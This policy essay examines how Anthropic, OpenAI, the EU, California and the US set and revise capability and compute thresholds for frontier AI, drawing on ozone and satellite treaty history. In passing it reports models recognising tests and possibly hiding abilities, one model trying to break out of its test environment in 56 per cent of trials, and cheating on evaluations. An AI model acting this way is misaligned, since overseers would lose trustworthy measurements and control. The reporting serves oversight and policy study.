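Anthropic sorts its safeguards into AI Safety Levels, or ASLs. Until May 2025 all its models ran under ASL-2. The company trained them to refuse dangerous requests about weapons and defended their weights against opportunistic thieves. ASL-3 is meant to withstand skilled attackers without state backing. According to Anthropic, its policy required ASL-3 once a model reached a capability threshold. It also required ASL-3 if the company had not yet determined that the model was far enough below a threshold, so the safeguards could apply to a model that had not crossed one.

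The threshold concerned help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Anthropic had judged that Claude Sonnet 3.7 was below it but had warned that the next models might not be. In May 2025, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under ASL-3 safeguards before settling whether the model needed them, and reserved the right to loosen them if further tests showed it was below the threshold. It released Claude Sonnet 4 under ASL-2.

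ASL-3 added classifiers, separate AI models that screen requests and answers for help with these weapons. It also added more than 100 security controls, including a limit on how fast data can leave the computers that hold a model's weights, so a thief would need a long time to copy out such a large file.

The safeguards were ready at launch because Anthropic was already building them in October 2024, at least seven months earlier. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) explains that the company was preparing for later models, although its latest model at the time did not need them.

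About a week before the launch, Anthropic amended a footnote so that ASL-3 security no longer had to stop sophisticated insiders. The standard had previously excluded only highly sophisticated insiders working for a state. The company called the change minor, and it may have been. But a company that sets its own safeguard requirements can meet them on time partly by loosening them.

### Responsible Scaling Policy 3.0

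Anthropic had also described its policy as a commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without safeguards that kept the risk acceptable. Many people understood this as a promise to pause if the safeguards weren't ready. The promise always had an exception, which in 2023 covered only an extreme emergency, such as a reckless rival about to cause a catastrophe. GovAI points out that from the policy's second version on, Anthropic could lower its safeguards if another developer was about to pass a threshold without equivalent ones.

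By early 2026 models' ability to do AI research looked likely to test the pledge. Anthropic's AI R&D-4 threshold covered models that could fully automate the work of an entry-level remote researcher at the company. On 10 February Anthropic decided that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed it. But the company admitted that ruling out a crossing was becoming harder and took more subjective judgement than it would like, so it published a report on the model's sabotage risks anyway.

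Two weeks later, version 3.0 of the policy dropped the AI R&D-4 threshold. A model now crosses the new threshold if it could compress two years of AI progress at the 2018–2024 rate into one, which is roughly Anthropic's earlier definition of the next level up. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) also turned the most demanding safeguards into recommendations for the whole industry, and no longer implied that the company would pause without them.

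Anthropic gave several reasons. Its models now passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, which left the size of the risk unclear. A laboratory trial it supported to learn more gave ambiguous results, and such studies take so long that stronger models are available by the time they finish. With ambiguous results, Anthropic had a weak case for asking other companies or governments to act, and the US government had also shifted its attention to competitiveness and growth. Some of the later safeguards were also more than any single company could achieve alone. RAND says its highest standard for protecting model weights, meant to withstand the most capable states, is not currently possible to meet.

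The policy's main argument is that if one developer paused while its competitors continued, those with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the careful developer would lose its ability to do safety research.

GovAI already doubted that Anthropic would ever pause, and thinks it better to admit this than to keep a promise the company would not honour. But the change had a drawback, because actually pausing would have shown convincingly that a developer took the danger seriously. A report in which the developer calls the risk unacceptable while defending a release would attract much less attention.

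Anthropic still promises to delay in two situations. The first is when it has or will soon have a highly capable model and has clear evidence that no competitor is close behind. That fits poorly with Amodei's estimate that the leading American companies are often only a few months apart. The second is when every competitor with such a model can make a strong case that it has contained the risk, and Anthropic cannot yet do the same. That depends on competitors showing restraint, and Anthropic changed the policy because they had not shown it.

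Within nine months, on 10 November, Anthropic told investors that it had met the new threshold. It was preparing its share listing at the time. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) quotes the company's explanation that the decision rested on "what we expect from future models" and on the overall rate of progress, not on current models. In a document dated the day before, the company had judged that its newest release, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold, though it called this uncertain. Both statements can be true, but a developer that may judge by a released model, an unreleased one or a trend has considerable freedom to choose when a threshold is met, and Anthropic used that freedom here to declare it early.

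Under the policy, Anthropic then had to pursue ambitious security research, keep central logs of all critical development work, and publish risk reports that an outside expert reviews. At the end of November, it postponed the initial training of its next frontier model from November to January and moved more than 100 additional employees to safety work. Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that Amodei said no incident had prompted the delay. The threshold may have contributed to the delay, but the policy did not require it. Under the policy that version 3.0 replaced, much the same finding would have required security beyond ASL-3 before the company continued, unless it invoked the exception.

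### OpenAI's "High" and "Critical" designations

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework has two levels of dangerous capability. A model at "High" needs safeguards before release, and one at "Critical" also needs them during development, even if no release is planned. The April 2025 version calls for halting further development until OpenAI has specified safeguards that meet a Critical standard, according to Help Net Security's *GPT-6.1 Terra meets OpenAI's Critical cyber threshold* (2026).

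In June 2025 OpenAI announced that its models were approaching the High capability level in biology and described the safeguards, testing and security it was preparing. The next month it treated ChatGPT Agent, a model that could carry out tasks on a computer, as High in biology. In February 2026 it treated GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model, as High in cybersecurity. Both times it acted as a precaution, without firm evidence that the model had reached that level.

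A model is Critical in cybersecurity if it can find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected real systems without human help. It is also Critical if it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on a hardened target given only a general goal. A series of steps followed over a few weeks because GPT-6 Astra was approaching this level. The table draws on OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities*, *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* and *Path to Astra* (all 2026).

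| Date in 2026 | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|
| July | After the Hugging Face attack, paused its frontier models in research clusters wherever they could run code or use tools to reach the internet |
| 7 August | Announced that it could not rule out Critical for Astra, and paused work on Astra that fell short of stricter security rules |
| 18 August | Disclosed a two-week pause in reinforcement learning for its latest models intended for release, and kept its largest planned run on hold |
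| 28 August | Restarted the large run |
| 1 September | Designated Astra as Critical and judged its safeguards sufficient for release |
| 3 September | Began to release Astra |

The evidence was much stronger than for the earlier designations. Astra got a perfect score on a public test of developing attacks from known flaws. OpenAI was concerned that some of the test material might have been in the model's training data, so it built a new test from 20 more recent flaws. Astra did far better on it than GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier model. In trials led by experts, Astra also broke through the defences of a hardened browser and a hardened operating system.

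OpenAI made the judgement itself. Its *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) says an internal advisory group may review such decisions and a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board may oversee them.

The release restrictions applied only to advanced cyber work. Ordinary customers would get Astra with safeguards against such work, while a small group of testers would get access for it, followed by a wider group of defenders. Astra refused 91.5 per cent of the requests in OpenAI's set of cyber jailbreak tests, compared with 59 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol. Other layers, such as classifiers and account monitoring, would have to catch the remaining requests, about one in twelve.

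These steps followed the framework, but the rule about halting development had little to do with them. By the time OpenAI classified Astra as Critical, it had also judged the safeguards sufficient, so the rule did not require a halt. The pauses came earlier, and OpenAI attributes them to both the Hugging Face attack and the possibility that Astra was Critical. Astra was not involved in that attack, and OpenAI had not classified any earlier model as Critical. An accident involving less capable models therefore slowed development at least as much as the threshold did.

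OpenAI estimates that its expanded monitoring adds roughly 20 per cent to the cost of running the monitored models. If the system flags a likely breach of a critical security boundary, staff should pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm.

In October OpenAI released GPT-6.1 Terra, which also meets the Critical threshold, to most of its paying users at half the price of its predecessor. OpenAI recommends the model for processing invoices. The release was consistent with the framework because Terra kept Astra's protections. But the rule for the Critical level calls for halting development, and OpenAI released Terra less than two months after the first Critical designation.

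OpenAI has since come to rely on reviews at every stage. A model must now pass one before it moves from research to use by employees, and another before release. OpenAI has held back GPT-6.1 Astra while it works to meet its safety standards. Under these reviews, a model is held back by default until somebody approves it, so nobody has to notice when it becomes dangerous. A company can still approve a model too readily.

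### What the tests can measure

METR summarises a model's ability as a time horizon, the length of task, measured by how long a skilled person would need, that the model completes half the time. Its estimates for GPT-5.6 Sol ranged from 11.3 hours to more than 270, depending on how it scored attempts in which the model cheated. If time horizons double every four months, the gap between those figures represents

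$$4 \times \log_2\frac{270}{11.3} \approx 18\ \text{months}$$

of progress. Suppose that a law had imposed a limit at 100 hours. By one estimate, GPT-5.6 Sol would already have been far over it. By the other, developers would have had about another year.

Hard tests also stop measuring progress once models reach the maximum score. Astra's perfect score on the public test did not show how much more it could do, and no later model can improve on that score. In 2026 the best models saturated some very difficult benchmarks within months. If a rule names a particular test, regulators will soon have to replace that test, and developers can then reopen the argument about where the threshold lies.

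Models sometimes recognise that they are being tested, and Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists as a limitation that this may happen more often than the company believes. A model that recognises a test could hide its abilities or behave better than usual, depending on what is being tested. OpenAI gave its models very hard cyber tasks in a simulation where they could try to break into the surrounding systems instead of doing the work. GPT-5.6 Sol tried to do so in 56 per cent of the tests and Astra never did. This is an improvement, but Rodriguez reported that Astra could tell about half the time that it was in a test, so its everyday conduct may be worse.

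OpenAI wants to base industry-wide thresholds on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, but its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, concedes that perplexity misses gains from reasoning. According to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), OpenAI calculated its published figures with internal code, so outsiders cannot check them. Anews reported that the company would make the first threshold depend on whether developers can still monitor a model's behaviour reliably. This is much closer to the danger than perplexity is, but regulators would need a separate test for it.

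Scientific uncertainty remains even when outsiders do the measuring. METR spent 11 weeks studying Anthropic's research and estimated that its models had improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* gives a 95 per cent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. A threshold at twice the earlier pace would fall inside that interval, so even this unusually thorough study could not have shown whether Anthropic had crossed it. (Anthropic's own threshold uses a different baseline, the progress of 2018 to 2024.)

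### How early a trigger has to come

The earlier example of cyber safeguards showed that work on a slow safeguard has to start well before capability reaches the dangerous level $D$. If capability doubles every $d$ months and the safeguard takes $m$ months to put in place, the trigger has to be at $D/2^{m/d}$, which is a quarter of $D$ when $d=4$ and $m=8$.

Eight months is realistic. On 19 February 2026, Anthropic set a goal of finding jailbreaks in its classifiers at least as well as the outsiders in its bug bounty programme combined. *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that the company met this goal on 6 October, about seven and a half months later and ahead of its target date. The ASL-3 safeguards took at least seven months.

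Measurement error calls for a wider margin. If the true capability may be up to $k$ times the measured one, the trigger has to be at

$$\frac{D}{k \cdot 2^{m/d}}.$$

If tests could miss half of a model's ability ($k=2$), the trigger in the example would fall from a quarter of the dangerous level to an eighth. Slow recognition has the same effect as a slower safeguard. UA.News' *Anthropic may soon reach the AI self-improvement threshold* reports that Anthropic admitted it has not always noticed a marked acceleration immediately. A four-month delay in recognition would raise $m$ from 8 to 12 and lower the trigger from an eighth to a sixteenth.

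The doubling time can change too. If capability had been doubling every eight months when regulators set the trigger, they would have put it at half the dangerous level to get eight months' warning, ignoring measurement error. If progress then became twice as fast, the trigger would have to be a quarter of the dangerous level to give the same warning. Under the old trigger, a developer could report every result honestly and still begin the phase four months too late. Regulators should therefore recalculate the trigger whenever the pace changes.

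These calculations greatly simplify danger by treating it as a point on a single scale. Nobody has a number for the level at which a model can attack hardened systems alone. But OpenAI's dates give a sense of how little time there can be. By 7 August, it could no longer rule out that Astra was Critical. If Critical safeguards had taken eight months to build, OpenAI would have had to begin in early December 2025 to have them by then, and in December it had not yet treated any model as High in cybersecurity. It had safeguards it considered sufficient less than a month after the August warning, partly because it had been strengthening them with each release since February.

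A wide margin is a greater burden under some rules than under others. At four months per doubling, a trigger at a sixteenth of the dangerous level comes 16 months before the danger. Few developers would object to starting work on classifiers that early, since Anthropic's added only moderately to the cost of running a model. Anthropic could apply ASL-3 on mere suspicion because a false alarm would do it little harm. Pausing 16 months early would be far more burdensome, and a company that did so on suspicion alone could lose its place in the industry.

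Anthropic's earlier policy tried to build in a margin by requiring tests to show that a model would remain below a threshold even with six times as much scaling. After the first year, Anthropic found that its tests in one area were not designed to show this, and that its methods could not predict the margin with confidence. It relied on rough predictions instead.

### Whether outsiders or a law would have changed the outcome

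Outside evaluators would probably have changed little in May 2025, because Anthropic acted before it was sure that it had to, though they might have objected to the exemption for insiders. They could have done more in February 2026. Under the old policy, Anthropic had a financial reason not to declare that a threshold had been reached, and outside evaluators would not have shared it. But they would have had to judge from the same inconclusive biology results.

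The record since then is mildly encouraging. METR published its findings on Anthropic's pace five days before the company declared the research threshold met. But Anthropic had told investors early that month that it might soon meet the threshold, so the study may have made no difference. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, thezvi notes that METR questioned the methods behind Anthropic's risk report but agreed that the risk was low. Such criticism is useful even when the evaluator accepts the conclusion, because the same reasoning may fail for the next model.

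A law would have dealt more directly with Anthropic's main reason for dropping its pledge. If every American developer had to stop at the same threshold, a careful company would not fall behind its domestic competitors by stopping. The state laws on frontier AI do not require this. thezvi cites a complaint by Nathan Calvin, a critic of Anthropic, that the framework the company wrote for legal compliance has no binding provisions on models it uses internally.

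Amodei's November proposal would go much further by letting a regulator block training, internal use or release if the risk was unacceptable. With Astra, the regulator would have had 25 days between OpenAI's first warning and its decision that the safeguards were sufficient. It could have demanded more time for outsiders to attack those safeguards, and it might have blocked Terra's general release. OpenAI might have accepted such a delay more readily if its competitors had faced the same rule.

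However, a law tied only to the Critical level would not have prevented the attack on Hugging Face, because OpenAI had not placed the models responsible at that level. A duty to secure the places where companies test their models would have had a better chance of preventing it, and would not have depended on anyone's estimate of how capable the models were.

A law would still have to settle who bears the burden of proof. It could safely copy Anthropic's old rule, under which doubt counted against the developer, for safeguards that cost little. If it applied the same rule to a halt in development, companies would have to stop whenever the science was uncertain, which, judging by the evidence from 2026, would be most of the time.

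## Whether early measures become hard to change

A rule written under so much uncertainty will probably need correcting, and the fear of lock-in is that nobody will correct it. Compute thresholds are a good test because the number in a law stays the same while the technology changes, and the EU, California and the US government each provided for changing theirs in a different way.

### How quickly a compute threshold ages

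The comparison between a FLOP cap and SALT I assumed that the computation needed for a given ability halves every year. In most recent estimates, it falls faster. If it falls to a third each year, the $10^{24}$ FLOP cap in MIRI's draft agreement would after two years allow models as capable as those that took $9 \times 10^{24}$ FLOP when the cap was set. If it falls to a sixth each year, the cap would allow models as capable as those that took $3.6 \times 10^{25}$ FLOP, well above the EU's threshold. The coalition would have to lower the cap to keep out models with the same abilities.

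| Yearly fall in computation needed | What a $10^{24}$ run matches after two years | Cap that would keep out the same models by then | Time until a $10^{24}$ run matches an original $10^{26}$ run |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2-fold | $4 \times 10^{24}$ | $2.5 \times 10^{23}$ | 6.6 years |
| 3-fold | $9 \times 10^{24}$ | $1.1 \times 10^{23}$ | 4.2 years |
| 6-fold | $3.6 \times 10^{25}$ | $2.8 \times 10^{22}$ | 2.6 years |
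| 60-fold | $3.6 \times 10^{27}$ | $2.8 \times 10^{20}$ | 1.1 years |

All four rates come from the recent literature. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites a 2024 study that put the yearly improvement at roughly two- to sixfold. *The Closing Window* (2026), a paper on how governments could lose the ability to restrain AI, collects estimates from threefold to sixtyfold. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) used scores on 38 tests to place 179 models on a single scale of ability, and found rates higher than those in earlier work but broadly consistent with them. Treaty drafters therefore could not say with confidence whether a $10^{24}$ cap would be badly out of date in one year or in six.

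These rates also might not continue under a cap. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) argues that most of the measured gains between 2017 and 2023 could come from two changes that help more as models get larger: the switch to the transformer design, and a better balance between model size and the amount of training data. During those years the computation used to train notable models was growing about fourfold a year. If much of the progress in algorithms depended on that growth, a cap that stopped it would also make the threshold go out of date more slowly. That would help MIRI's plan, but the argument rests partly on extrapolation, and it covers a period before companies began training models to reason at length.

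Like the cap, the limit on unmonitored chips becomes less effective as the compute needed to train a model of a given capability falls. Under MIRI's draft, the owner of 16 H100s would need about two years to complete a training run of $10^{24}$ FLOP. If that requirement fell threefold a year, the same cluster could after two years train an equally capable model in about 80 days, or in about 20 days if it fell sixfold a year. *The Closing Window* describes the end of this process, when a single consumer graphics card is enough to train a catastrophically dangerous model and controls on compute no longer work.

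Computation used after training adds to the problem. A company can have a model reason for longer, or answer the same question many times and pick the best attempt. *Beyond Training* (2026) suggests that an ability that takes $10^{26}$ FLOP of training in a model that answers in one pass may take only $10^{24}$ in a system that uses more computation to answer. These figures are illustrative, but a hundredfold reduction is as large as four years of threefold annual progress. *Beyond Training* also finds that every existing regime attaches its duties only to training.

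One proposed repair is to count both. *A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* (2025) suggests a weighted sum of logarithms, which could be written as

$$w_1 \log C_{\text{training}} + w_2 \log C_{\text{use}}.$$

If the measure gives equal weight to training and use, a developer who cut training computation a hundredfold and increased computation during use a hundredfold would get the same score. The measure is sensible in principle but awkward as a legal threshold. A developer knows how much computation went into training before releasing a model, but customers can decide to use more computation for its answers years later. An unchanged model could therefore cross the threshold, possibly after its weights had become public.

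### Raise the threshold or lower it?

Better algorithms seem to be a reason to lower compute thresholds, but much of the pressure in Europe has been to raise the EU's. Both make sense, because a threshold can serve two purposes. A cap like MIRI's is meant to prevent a dangerous ability, so it has to fall as that ability takes less compute to reach. The EU's threshold has to rise as companies train larger models, because it is meant to pick out the most advanced models of the day. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele et al., 2025), a study for the Commission, recommends the second use, with the threshold set to capture the top 10 to 20 models, because tracking a fixed level of ability gets harder as algorithms improve.

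The two purposes soon lead to very different numbers. EU legislators settled on $10^{25}$ FLOP in December 2023. According to the *International AI Safety Report*, the computation behind the largest models has grown about fivefold a year. A threshold that had followed this growth for three years would now be

$$10^{25} \times 5^3 = 1.25 \times 10^{27},$$

while one that had followed threefold gains in efficiency would be

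$$\frac{10^{25}}{3^3} \approx 3.7 \times 10^{23}.$$

The first is more than 3,000 times the second. A legislature cannot tell whether its threshold has become too high or too low unless it has decided what the threshold is for.

The EU gave itself an unusually easy way to change its compute threshold. Under Article 51 of the AI Act, the Commission "shall" amend the threshold when necessary to reflect the state of the art, which the law firm Pinsent Masons reads as a statutory duty. The Commission does this through a delegated act, which takes effect unless the Parliament or the member states object within three months, a period either can extend by three more. The Commission can also add other indicators of ability, so it could presumably take account of computation during use without amending the Act. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025), which proposes a global "pause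 button" for AI, cites this procedure as an example of how regulators should be able to revise thresholds quickly.

The Commission has not used its power to change the threshold. In July 2025 it was about to brief member states on its plans for an update, according to *EU countries will soon be informed on updating 'systemic' AI model threshold* (Bertuzzi, 2025). France and Germany wanted a higher threshold to ease the burden on their own companies. In February 2026 the Commission listed a review among its priorities for the year, according to *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (LexisNexis, 2026). In April, *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (Bertuzzi, 2026) reported that tens of models would probably exceed the threshold within months and that the Commission had still not committed to a change. The Act as amended in July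 kept the threshold at $10^{25}$. The Act's new scientific panel met on 23 November. The topics listed in *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting* (European Commission) ranged from cyber risk to loss of control but did not include the threshold.

So a legal power or even a duty to amend a threshold does not guarantee an amendment. The Commission may have had good reasons to wait. Companies were preparing for enforcement to begin in August 2026, and Bertuzzi notes the tension between keeping up with the market and giving companies predictable rules. The delay has probably done limited harm so far, because a threshold that is too low mainly burdens more companies than necessary, and a provider can argue that its model is an exception and poses no systemic risk. The Commission can also designate a dangerous model that falls below the threshold. The same delay would be far more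 serious under a cap, because an outdated cap would allow companies to build the models it was supposed to prevent.

### Recommendations in California, revocation in Washington

California's SB 53 covers models trained with more than $10^{26}$ FLOP, counting later fine-tuning, and places its heaviest duties on developers with more than \$500 million in annual revenue. Beginning by 1 January 2027, the state's Department of Technology must recommend each year whether to update these definitions. It must consider, among other things, whether developers can tell in advance that a definition covers them and whether outsiders can verify it. The department can't change the definitions itself, so the legislature would have to pass a new law.

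An earlier bill, SB 1047, would have let a state agency set the compute threshold by regulation from 2027. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in 2024. SB 53's procedure is slower, but it guarantees a yearly review, which the EU's does not. The first recommendations are not due for another few weeks, so it is too early to say whether legislators will act on them.

President Biden's 2023 executive order had the most flexible threshold. It told the commerce secretary to define which models companies must report and to update the definition regularly. Until the secretary did so, the threshold was $10^{26}$ FLOP. In September 2024 the Commerce Department proposed a rule that would have made the reports quarterly. The department had not finished the rule when President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, less than fifteen months after Biden signed it.

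A president can issue an executive order without Congress, and a successor can revoke it just as easily, as happened with the Biden administration's reporting duty. Early measures of this kind are therefore less likely to become permanent, but also less reliable as preparation for later ones. The testing institute that the Biden administration set up at the same time lasted longer. The Trump administration renamed it CAISI in June 2025, dropping "safety" from the name, but kept the institute and its work with companies. Companies and security officials both had some use for an expert body that could test models, while hardly anyone stood to lose when the reporting duty ended.

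### The Montreal Protocol and its substitute

The Montreal Protocol of 1987 is the standard example of a limit that began modestly and tightened fast. It restricted chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), which were then common in refrigerators, spray cans and foams and were destroying the ozone layer, the part of the atmosphere that blocks most ultraviolet light. The treaty required developed countries to freeze their consumption of the main CFCs at the 1986 level from mid-1989, cut it by 20 per cent from mid-1993 and by half from mid-1998, though scientists already suspected that this was not enough.

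The members could correct it because they had agreed in advance on how to change the numbers. Under the treaty, an adjustment changes the schedule for a chemical already controlled, while an amendment is needed for other changes, such as adding a new chemical. Members try to adopt an adjustment by consensus, but a qualified majority is enough if that fails. The adjustment then binds every member about six months after formal notice, without ratification, and a country that cannot accept it has to leave the treaty. An amendment binds only the countries that ratify it.

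At a meeting in London in June 1990, the members of the Montreal Protocol adjusted the CFC schedule to a complete phase-out by 2000. They also adopted an amendment that added more chemicals and created a fund for developing countries. The adjustment took effect in March 1991 and the amendment in August 1992. In Copenhagen in 1992, the members moved the CFC phase-out for developed countries up to the start of 1996, with small exceptions for essential uses. Under the original treaty, those countries could still have used half their 1986 amount in 2000.

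The procedure was only part of the reason for this speed. Evidence of damage to the ozone layer grew stronger just after countries signed the treaty, and a small number of companies made most of the world's CFCs. DuPont, the largest, had long resisted controls but began supporting an international limit in 1986 and announced in 1988 that it would stop making CFCs. It was developing substitutes and could expect to sell them once a treaty closed the market for CFCs. The treaty also provided for expert assessments at least every four years, so members regularly received advice on what had become technically possible.

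Hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs) were among the main substitutes. They contain no chlorine and so do not harm the ozone layer, but many are powerful greenhouse gases. Over a century, the most common one in car air conditioners warms the planet more than a thousand times as much as the same mass of carbon dioxide. By the time governments tried to restrict HFCs, manufacturers had designed refrigerators and air conditioners around them, and demand was growing quickly in hot countries. Several governments proposed controls in 2009, but others, including India, objected that gases harmless to the ozone layer belonged under the climate treaties.

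Because the treaty did not yet cover HFCs, members had to amend it rather than adjust it. They agreed on the Kigali Amendment in October 2016, seven years after the first proposals, and it took effect in 2019 for the countries that had ratified it. It cuts HFC use by 80 to 85 per cent over several decades, and gives India and some other hot countries the latest deadlines. The US Senate approved it only in 2022. By then American chemical companies were selling newer refrigerants and supported the change, much as DuPont had come to support limits on CFCs.

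HFCs were still better than the CFCs they replaced, which also warm the planet, usually more. The members would have been wrong to wait for a perfect substitute. But while they could easily tighten the limit they had already thought of, they had to negotiate for years to add one on HFCs, which they had not anticipated needing.

A limit on training could encourage a substitute that later needs controls of its own, as HFCs did. Companies that may not train larger models would spend more computation on running existing ones, and might build data centres and products around that. The AI Futures Project's allocation rule would require them to use at least 70 per cent of their chips for customers. If regulators later found that very long reasoning or huge numbers of cooperating agents had become the main danger, they would have to restrict chips on which customers had come to rely. If the AI treaty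 listed only training computation as adjustable, they would also need to amend it, as the ozone negotiators needed to do for HFCs in 2009. It would be safer to define computation during use as a controlled quantity from the start, even with no limit on it at first.

### Supporters, opponents and the next step

DuPont's change of mind shows that a measure can make later measures easier by changing what companies want. Climate policy researchers have developed this idea into a theory of sequencing. Jonas Meckling, Thomas Sterner and Gernot Wagner argued in *Nature Energy* in 2017 that California and the European Union had followed a politically effective order, supporting clean technologies first and putting a price on carbon later. The support lowered the cost of cutting emissions and created companies, workers and investors who gained from stricter policy.

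In *Nature Climate Change* the following year, Michael Pahle and colleagues used Germany and California to describe the barriers that an early step can lower. These include cost, opposition from groups that would lose, weak institutions, and the fear that other countries will not do their share. On this view, some lock-in is desirable, and a government that wants stricter rules later should choose early measures that make retreat difficult.

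A 2010 vote in California offers one test of this theory. Two Texas oil refiners were the main funders of a ballot measure to suspend the state's climate law until unemployment fell. Clean-technology investors helped fund the campaign against the measure, and about 62 per cent of voters rejected it. The state's carbon market opened two years later. Californians might have kept the law anyway, so one vote does not prove the theory. But the investors would have had much less reason to fund the campaign if the state had not supported renewable energy earlier.

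The same supporters can defend a bad measure. Meckling and his co-authors warn that companies may capture excessive profits and that policy may lock in particular technologies. Germany guaranteed solar panel owners twenty years of high prices for their electricity, and by 2017 households were paying almost 7 cents per kilowatt-hour to finance renewable electricity. The programme helped make solar power cheap around the world, but German consumers were still paying for the early panels long after newer ones cost far less.

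Other measures mainly create opponents. Australia began charging large polluters for their carbon emissions in July 2012. The opposition campaigned against the charge as a tax on households, won the 2013 election and repealed it in July 2014. The charge had imposed a visible cost on many people and given few of them a reason to defend it, although much of the money went to tax cuts and benefits. The new government also tried to abolish a public bank that its predecessor had created to finance clean energy, but the bank had borrowers and earned a return on its loans, and the Senate refused to abolish it.

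AI audits look more like the bank. Independent evaluators, security companies and makers of monitoring equipment would earn money from them, and developers who had already paid for compliance would want their competitors to do the same. There is already some evidence of this. Less than a year after California passed SB 53, OpenAI was asking Congress to write the main elements of the California, New York and Illinois laws into federal law.

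But people who support audits may not support a limit. A solar company sells more panels when the carbon price rises, whereas an auditor may have fewer models to audit when a cap stops companies from building them. Auditors could therefore support audits but not a cap. A compute cap is closer to Australia's carbon charge, because AI companies, chipmakers and data-centre owners would bear its cost immediately, while the people it protected might never know they had benefited. Advocates of a cap would need the support of businesses that profit from it. These might include companies selling Aguirre's "Tool AI" and firms whose products depend on models not changing every few months, but neither group has organised to support a cap yet.

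### An interim agreement that ended

Governments can also guard against lock-in by calling an arrangement temporary and promising to negotiate its successor. Intelsat, which built the first global network of communications satellites, began this way in August 1964, when a small group of mostly Western countries signed an interim agreement. The United States had nearly all the technology, so it got most of the control. Comsat, a company Congress had created for the purpose, held 61 per cent of the investment and votes and managed the system.

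Other members accepted this partly because it was temporary. The interim agreement required a report on permanent arrangements by the start of 1969 and aimed to have them in force a year later. Negotiations took longer, and the permanent agreements took effect in February 1973. The interim agreement stayed in force until then, so the three-year delay did not interrupt service. The permanent agreements limited any member to 40 per cent of the votes on the governing board and gradually moved management from Comsat to an international staff.

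The United States gave up its majority in Intelsat, a kind of change that people who fear lock-in think a leader will never accept. It wanted a single global network with many members, and the other members could threaten to build their own. American power during the interim period still had lasting effects. When France and Germany built the Symphonie satellite in the early 1970s, the United States would launch it only if they did not use it commercially, citing the two countries' obligations to Intelsat. The dispute helped persuade European governments to pay for their own rocket, Ariane.

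Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026), which its author calls work in progress, takes Intelsat as its preferred model. A coalition of democratic countries would have a monopoly on developing AGI, and the United States would have 52 per cent of the votes. Major decisions would need two-thirds of the votes and the agreement of two-thirds of the founding members. The author wants to avoid locking in major decisions where possible, so the draft treaty is interim, with permanent arrangements due within five years of the development of AGI or in 2045, whichever comes first.

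The weak point is the date set for negotiating the permanent arrangements. In 1969 Comsat's partners could still bargain because satellites did not give the United States the power to ignore them. Five years after AGI, the country with the most control over it might have that power. Forethought proposes to split the encrypted model weights among the founding members and give each of them access to switches that shut down the data centres. These safeguards might preserve the partners' bargaining power, if they worked against a government using AGI to defeat them. Negotiating the permanent arrangements before AGI would be safer, because the members would still need one another.

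### When federal rules displace state rules

Replacing one set of rules with another can leave a period with neither in force. This risk arises in the United States because Congress can override state law, a power known as pre-emption. OpenAI's June 2026 blueprint proposed "reverse federalism", in which states would experiment first, and Congress would then adopt the common elements of their laws and prevent states from regulating the same risks. The early state laws would serve as a first phase, and companies would then have one set of rules instead of several.

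Fatima Faisal Khan of the Institute for Security and Technology, a think tank, reviewed each provision of OpenAI's blueprint and objected to the order in which they would probably take effect. Congress can override state law with a single sentence, but the federal rules would depend on tests for loss of control, measures of how far AI is speeding up its own development, and a supply of qualified assessors, none of which exist yet. If Congress overrode state law first, SB 53 and its penalties could disappear years before CAISI could replace them. Khan points out that four years after Congress passed a 2022 law on reporting cyber incidents, the government had still not settled which incidents companies must report.

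The objection is convincing, but it applies more to some duties than others. Khan says the transparency duties are almost ready, because companies already publish safety frameworks and Congress could copy the format from California and the EU. Congress could safely pre-empt state transparency laws as soon as the federal version took effect. Pre-emption would leave a gap where the federal duty depended on methods still under development.

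SB 53 already contains a small solution. California's emergency services office may designate a federal reporting rule that is at least as strict as the state's, and developers can then report incidents under the federal rule instead. Congress could apply the same principle more widely by pre-empting each state duty only after CAISI certifies that its federal replacement is working. Companies would dislike following both systems in the meantime, but they would also have a reason to help CAISI finish.

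Congress could also leave a state free to go further. When it pre-empted state standards for new car emissions in 1967, it let California apply for permission to set stricter ones, and ten years later it let other states copy them. That exception allowed a second regulator to operate for more than half a century, although in 2025 Congress and President Trump revoked several of the permissions. The politics of AI pre-emption may also change. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) cites a report that Democrats won both chambers of Congress in November, partly because of concerns about AI and data centres.

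### Designs that kept measures changeable

The ozone treaty's members agreed in advance who could change its numerical limits, and kept that question separate from whether to have a treaty at all. Biden's executive order also had adjustable numbers, but a president could revoke the whole order with one signature. A statute that fixes the duty and lets a regulator revise the threshold, like the EU's, comes closest to the ozone model. But nothing forces the EU to decide whether to revise its threshold. The ozone treaty had regular expert assessments and Intelsat's interim agreement set a date for its report, whereas the Commission can consider the threshold indefinitely.

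For a cap on dangerous models, the law could make change the default. The threshold might fall threefold every year unless the regulator published reasons for a different figure. Suppose that the computation needed actually fell sixfold. After two years the automatic cap would be

$$\left(\frac{6}{3}\right)^2 = 4$$

times too high, while a fixed cap would be 36 times too high. If the true rate were only twofold, the automatic cap would be too strict by a factor of 2.25, and companies would have every reason to bring the regulator the evidence. An error in that direction is easier to correct, because the people who bear the cost know about it and have lawyers.

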